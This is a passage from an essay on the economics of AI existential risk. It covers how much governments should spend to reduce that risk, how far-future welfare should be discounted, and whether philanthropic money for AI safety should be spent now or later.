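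Another exception is risk that comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If developing it twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, total risk stays the same, because the dangerous period is half as long. If the yearly risk more than doubles, faster development raises total risk, unless society is already spending on safety and responds by spending more. Jones's gamble on AI is a risk of this kind.

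Trammell and Aschenbrenner study progress in all technologies at once, so their result doesn't cover a race in which AI advances much faster than the methods for controlling it. Their simulation gives a rough limit on the AI risk that a general speed-up would justify. A ten-year leap multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011, so AI that delivers that leap helps survival only if it adds less than about 1.1% to the risk of extinction. Even a leap straight to perfect safety would justify at most a 35% risk.

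A pause could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, better models and safety research. Following the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed for 18 months. Suppose the company instead works only on safety at first, for at most a year, and then follows the same development path, with every milestone delayed by the length of the pause. Because its stock of chips has grown during the pause, development needs a smaller share of them, leaving more for safety research. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These results depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which, as Gan stresses,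 nobody has measured.

### The price of a smaller risk

Economists price safety using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use roughly this figure. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies it to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than America's annual GDP per person of $85,000. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

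The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and real spending might remove very little of it. Jones's baseline therefore adds assumptions about how well the money works:

- Without any spending, the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1%.
- No amount of money can remove more than half of it.
- Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

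On these assumptions, Jones calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with other values, the average recommended spending is 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending should be at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.

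These results look far too high for their assumptions. Over ten years, 15.8% of GDP is about $134,000 a person. That spending removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be mismatched units. The equations measure income by the decade but the value of life in years of consumption, so they overvalue life by a factor of ten. With consistent units, 15.8% of GDP would be the right amount to spend on a 10% risk. At the baseline risk of 1%, the best amount would be zero, and the same is probably true in most of the simulations.

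A larger risk could still justify large spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With consistent units, a 5% risk would justify spending about 8% of GDP a year.

The result of zero is also unreliable, because it depends on a guess about how much the first dollars achieve. A simpler test, which avoids that guess, is to calculate how much the spending must lower the risk to be worthwhile. One per cent of American GDP is about $310 billion, or $860 a person. Spending that much for one year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by about 1 in 12,000. An extra $1 billion has to lower the risk by only about 1 in 3.6 million. The case for spending the first few billion is therefore much stronger than the case for spending 8% of GDP.

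Actual spending seems to be small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risks in 2020, though they think the figure is much higher if it includes regulation and work with other purposes. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP and said this was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". A 2025 forum post is titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, meaning by a factor of more than 1,000. One commenter asked how much risk each dollar removes.

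In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's main conclusion but points out that Jones doesn't identify who would pay for AI safety. If one country makes AI safer, every other country benefits, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Jones has suggested funding safety research with a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending much more than they do now to reduce the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They think longtermism goes too far for a democracy, because it would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. Relying on cost-benefit analysis instead seems right as political advice, since a finance ministry can apply the value of a statistical life without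 taking a position on the far future.

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that even if preventing each of several catastrophes is worth the cost, preventing all of them may not be. Suppose two catastrophes would each cost a fifth of starting income to prevent. With a curvature of 2 and a starting income of 1, giving up the first fifth lowers wellbeing by 0.25 units. Giving up the second lowers it by 0.42, because people are poorer by then. If preventing either catastrophe is worth 0.3 units, each project is worthwhile on its own, but society should pay for only one. This effect matters a great deal for a programme that takes 8% of GDP, but hardly matters for one that costs a few billion dollars.

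### Is extinction a special case?

Thorstad and two economists have challenged the longtermist argument that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the higher the risk, the weaker this argument becomes. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds only five years to that average, because a later catastrophe would probably end humanity within a few centuries anyway. If the risk were 1% a century, the same cut would add a hundred years.

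Longtermists can answer that the danger is temporary, so surviving this century opens up a very long future. They need something like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve to support that answer, so the conditions for the curve matter to them. Shulman and Thornley's case depends much less on the danger being temporary, since it rests mainly on the lives of people already alive.

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question the usual argument for treating extinction differently from smaller disasters, which is that extinction destroys all future generations while humanity recovers from anything less. In standard population models, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity leaves 10% fewer people at every later date. Preventing a 10% chance of that disaster therefore saves as many future lives as preventing a 1% chance of extinction,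 and it may be cheaper.

As Alexandrie and Eden explain in a later summary, the longtermist argument depends on the population recovering at least partly after a smaller catastrophe. Europe's population recovered after the Black Death, though it took well over a century. But survivors in that farming society had more land each, and it is much less clear that a modern population with low birth rates would recover.

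## How should the far future be discounted, and should money for it be spent now or later?

Jones's limit on acceptable AI risk and the present cost of a permanent loss both depend heavily on the discount rate. Economists usually derive this rate from a rule that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, the rate used for public decisions. δ is pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight only because it comes later. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η is the curvature of utility, as in Jones's models.

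The discount rate includes the term ηg because an extra dollar benefits richer people less. If η is 2, someone twice as rich gets a quarter as much benefit from it. With growth of 2% a year, the value of an extra dollar falls by 4% a year, even if nobody is impatient.

In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) describe a way to choose η by considering a transfer of one dollar from one person to another who consumes half as much. If the transfer is worthwhile as long as no more than half the dollar is lost on the way, η is 1, and if up to three-quarters can be lost, η is 2.

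The best-known dispute about these numbers concerns climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government, recommended large, immediate cuts in emissions, while the Yale economist William Nordhaus preferred to start slowly.

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,100 |

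The value of Nordhaus's δ used here comes from Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (2019). The other figures come from Greaves's survey *Discounting for climate change*, which puts Nordhaus's δ at 1% and the total at 5%.

Pure time preference explains only 1.4 points of the 4.1-point gap. If Nordhaus adopted Stern's rate of pure time preference (δ), his discount rate would still be 4.1%, and the million dollars would be worth about $16,600.

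For extinction, however, δ matters far more than ηg. The Ramsey rule applies to small changes in consumption, but extinction takes away whole lives, which keep their value as people get richer. If population and wellbeing stay constant, everything after the next 100 years makes up 22% of the total value of the future at a δ of 1.5%, and 90% at a δ of 0.1%.

### Is later wellbeing worth less?

Stern's 0.1% is a hazard rate rather than a true time preference. It is an assumed yearly risk that humanity goes extinct for reasons other than climate change. A future benefit is worth something only if people are still there to enjoy it, so Stern multiplies it by the chance that they are. At 0.1% a year, that chance is about 90% after a century and 37% after a thousand years.

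In the formula, a hazard rate works like pure time preference, but it is a belief about the world that evidence can change, and people can lower the hazard itself. Millner and Heal call both the 0.1% figure and the assumption that it stays constant somewhat arbitrary. The assumption matters more than the figure, because if the hazard instead falls towards zero, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, even the most distant future keeps about 65% of its weight, which is the chance that civilisation survives.

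The main argument for a zero rate of pure time preference is impartiality, since a headache in 2126 is as painful as the same headache today. GPI's 2020 agenda assumes a zero rate, and Mogensen notes that most moral philosophers accept one, including critics of utilitarianism such as John Rawls.

Greaves also reports Tyler Cowen's argument that a positive δ can rank an outcome as better even though it is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected. With a positive δ, her living in this century can still count as the better outcome. Discounting also has odd implications for the past. If a rate of 1% a year applies to the past as well as the future, a death 500 years ago counts as about 150 times as bad as one today.

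Nordhaus (2006), in *The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, objects that Stern's assumptions don't fit market behavior. If people cared about the future as much as the present, they would save more, and returns on investment would be lower than the roughly 6% that Nordhaus observes. But how people treat their own old age is weak evidence of what they owe to others. Unborn people also can't trade in today's markets, and the longest government bonds typically last 30 years.

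The market argument is partly right. If ordinary investments return 5%, a climate project that returns 2% may be better than spending the money on ourselves, but future people would gain more from inheriting the investments. Greaves separates the comparison with spending from the comparison with investing, and much of the dispute comes from mixing them up.

Another defence of discounting appeals to special duties. Parents may care more about their children than about strangers, and perhaps a little less about each later generation. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek defend discounting partly on such grounds. Derek Parfit objected that kinship gives no reason to discount grave harms and that the discount rate would have to decline over time. Mogensen finds neither objection convincing, but concedes that family ties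 connect each of us to only some future people. To address this, Mogensen treats humanity as a single community with duties to its own descendants.

This may justify some discounting, but hardly a constant 1.5% a year forever. At that rate, a person born in 500 years counts for less than a thousandth of a person today. People don't usually think a living stranger matters a thousand times less than their own child, so it is hard to see how weakening family ties could justify such a large discount.

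A zero rate also seems to require enormous sacrifices. Kenneth Arrow calculated that under plausible assumptions people would have to save over two-thirds of their income. Millner and Heal give an example with a 5% return and an η of 2 in which each generation should save 97.6%. They call this excessively burdensome.

The 97.6% is a share of wealth, though, not of income. A family that keeps 97.6% of its wealth each year spends 2.4% of it. Since the wealth earns 5%, the family is spending about half its income and saving the other half. In this model, where all income comes from wealth, people should save

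share of income = (return − δ) ÷ (η × return)

With η at 2, the share of income saved is 50% if δ is zero and 35% if δ is 1.5%. With Stern's values it is 98%. The extreme results therefore come more from setting η at 1 than from setting δ at zero. Saving half of income is still a lot to ask, especially to benefit people who will probably be richer, but technological progress that raises incomes without extra saving would reduce that share.

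Nordhaus imagines a "wrinkle" in the climate that costs 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. According to the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern*, he calculated that Stern's method would justify paying about $7 trillion today, or 15% of a year's world consumption, to remove it. That seems absurd, but at Stern's values half of the benefit comes more than 690 years after 2200, so the example also relies on knowing that the damage would last that long.

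### Disagreement among experts and governments

Millner and Heal use a 2018 survey in which economists who had published on discounting disagreed widely about δ and η. At one extreme, an economist chose zero for both, which makes $1 million in 100 years worth $1 million today. The other extreme was a δ of 6% and an η of 4, which makes the same sum worth $2 today if growth is 2%.

Millner and Heal propose pooling such views instead of choosing one. If Stern's and Nordhaus's rates get equal weight, $1 million in 100 years is worth an average of about $125,000 today, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.1%. The pooled rate is 3.2% for a benefit in ten years and 1.7% for one in 200 years. It falls with distance because distant benefits are worth almost nothing at Nordhaus's rate, so nearly all of the average comes from Stern's.

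Martin Weitzman made a similar argument in 1998 about uncertainty over the correct discount rate. Christian Gollier replied that averaging future values instead of present ones makes the rate rise for more distant dates. Greaves reports a broad consensus that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though economists still disagree about why.

Some governments use discount rates that fall over time. Britain's guidance for public projects sets 3.5% for the first 30 years, based on a δ of 1.5%, an η of 1 and growth of 2%. In its 2003 edition, the rate fell to 2% for benefits 126 to 200 years away and 1% beyond that. A French report of 2005 recommended 4% for the first 30 years and 2% afterwards. *Appropriate time discounting in the public sector*, an older British review, found that New Zealand, Australia and Canada instead based their rates on private returns.

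### The case for giving later

Trammell has applied this theory to charity. The idea, known as patient philanthropy, is to invest money now and give more later, when it may do more good.

Suppose most people have Nordhaus's preferences and the market return is 5.5%. Of this, 4 percentage points compensate savers for the falling value of money as people get richer, and 1.5 compensate them for impatience. A giver who isn't impatient needs only the 4 points to break even by waiting, so each year of waiting increases the good the money can do by 1.5%. After a century, the gift does about 4.5 times as much good as it would today.

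Impatient funders can strengthen a patient funder's case for spending later. Suppose an impatient foundation plans to spend $1 million on pandemic monitoring this year. If a patient one contributes $400,000, the impatient one may cut its own spending to $600,000, leaving the total unchanged. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) finds that in the simplest settings, patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient ones spend nothing later.

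A long-lived fund may lose its money. If $1 million is invested at a 5% real return, with a 1% risk each year of losing everything, the fund has a 61% chance of still existing after 50 years, when it would hold $12.2 million. Its expected value is therefore about $7.4 million.

That is 7.4 times as much money, but not necessarily 7.4 times as much good. If the cost of doing the same good rises by 4% a year, it also grows 7.4-fold in 50 years, and waiting has no advantage. A 4% rise is quite realistic, since the Ramsey rule gives that figure for cash gifts to people whose consumption grows by 2% a year, if η is 2. Patient giving looks better for causes whose costs rise more slowly, or where research is likely to uncover much better opportunities.

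Other risks also reduce the benefit. Later trustees may stop caring about the founder's aims, which is known as value drift. A 1% chance of this each year would lower the expected $7.4 million to $4.5 million. Governments may also tax or seize the fund. Even without value drift, a 25% tax on its returns would leave an expected $4.0 million. In *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell argues that the benefits of waiting outweigh both financial risks and changes in values. That may be true for some causes, but a yearly gain of 1.5% is small enough that modest errors in the estimates could erase it.

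Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that donors could give the money to poor people now and let them invest it. If the recipients would rather spend it, why should a foundation wait on their behalf? This is a good objection to delaying help for people alive today. It is weaker against a fund meant to help people who don't exist yet, or to pay for something individuals can't buy, such as a lower risk of extinction.

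### Is this an unusually influential time?

Waiting to spend is a mistake if money can do far more good now than it ever will again. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped write GPI's 2020 agenda, has argued that we should be sceptical that it can. If humanity lasts another 10,000 centuries, a century picked at random has about a one in 10,000 chance of being the most influential, so we would need very strong evidence to conclude that ours is.

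But this century differs from a random one because it is among the first in which humanity could destroy itself, and if it did, later generations would have no influence. Donors also don't need to believe that this is the most influential time in history. In the example above, they should give now if a dollar does more than 7.4 times as much good today as it will in 50 years, after allowing for higher costs.

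Trammell has also doubted that we live in the most important time. In the forum discussion *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a commenter said Trammell's views had "aged very well". Rapid progress in AI is the strongest reason to disagree, because money spent in 2076 can't prevent a catastrophe in the 2030s.

### When to spend on AI safety

In a simple model, the best rate of spending on AI safety depends heavily on AI timelines. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that the opportunity to make AI safer ends, either because the problem is solved or because it is too late. Suppose also that every doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of safety. A donor with no pure time preference should then spend a share of the fund each year equal to the chance that the opportunity ends. That means spending 1% of the fund each year if the chance is 1%, and 20% if it is 20%.

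In this model, the return on investments doesn't affect how fast a donor should spend. A higher return makes waiting more attractive, but it also makes the donor richer, and these effects cancel out. Two donors with the same ethics can therefore spend at very different speeds if they disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

The model leaves out changes in what money can buy. MacAskill has recently argued for saving some money for an intelligence explosion, when donors could pay for AI systems that fully replace human researchers. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that AI can already do many tasks and that people should spend money while they still have some power in the world. Giving now also creates more opportunities to donate over the next one to five years. Manifund runs grant programmes, so it has an obvious interest in donors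 spending soon, and it suggests, among other things, giving $100 million to its own programme. In August 2026, a commenter on a forum copy of the post quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants donors to spend "as quickly as possible" if they expect an intelligence explosion soon.

The case for spending early seems stronger for AI safety. Training researchers takes years, and a donor who waits for much better AI has to trust that AI with the problem the money was meant to solve. MacAskill's argument works better for money the field can't use well today.

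Explosive growth would not by itself make it better to wait. In the standard model from the discussion of capital taxes, machines return 20% a year and consumption grows by 18%. A fund would grow very fast, but as people got richer, the benefit of an extra dollar would fall almost as fast, so the gain from waiting would still be only 2% a year. The gain would be much larger for recipients left out of the boom, such as people in countries without AI companies.

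Some large donors are choosing to spend faster. Fortune's *Charitable giving* reported in January 2026 that the Gates Foundation planned to give away $9 billion that year, ahead of its closure in 2045, and that Anthropic's co-founders were giving away 80% of their wealth. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors hold perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets at current valuations. It calls a spending rate of about 10% a year plausible, which would mean $40 billion annually, but cautions that both figures are highly uncertain. In the simple model, 10% is the right rate for a donor who expects the opportunity to last ten years on average.

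So much money could give smaller donors a reason to donate early, before the best projects are fully funded. Alexander Berger, who runs the large funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also sees a need for early money. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate. Regulators could later hire people whose training donors fund now.
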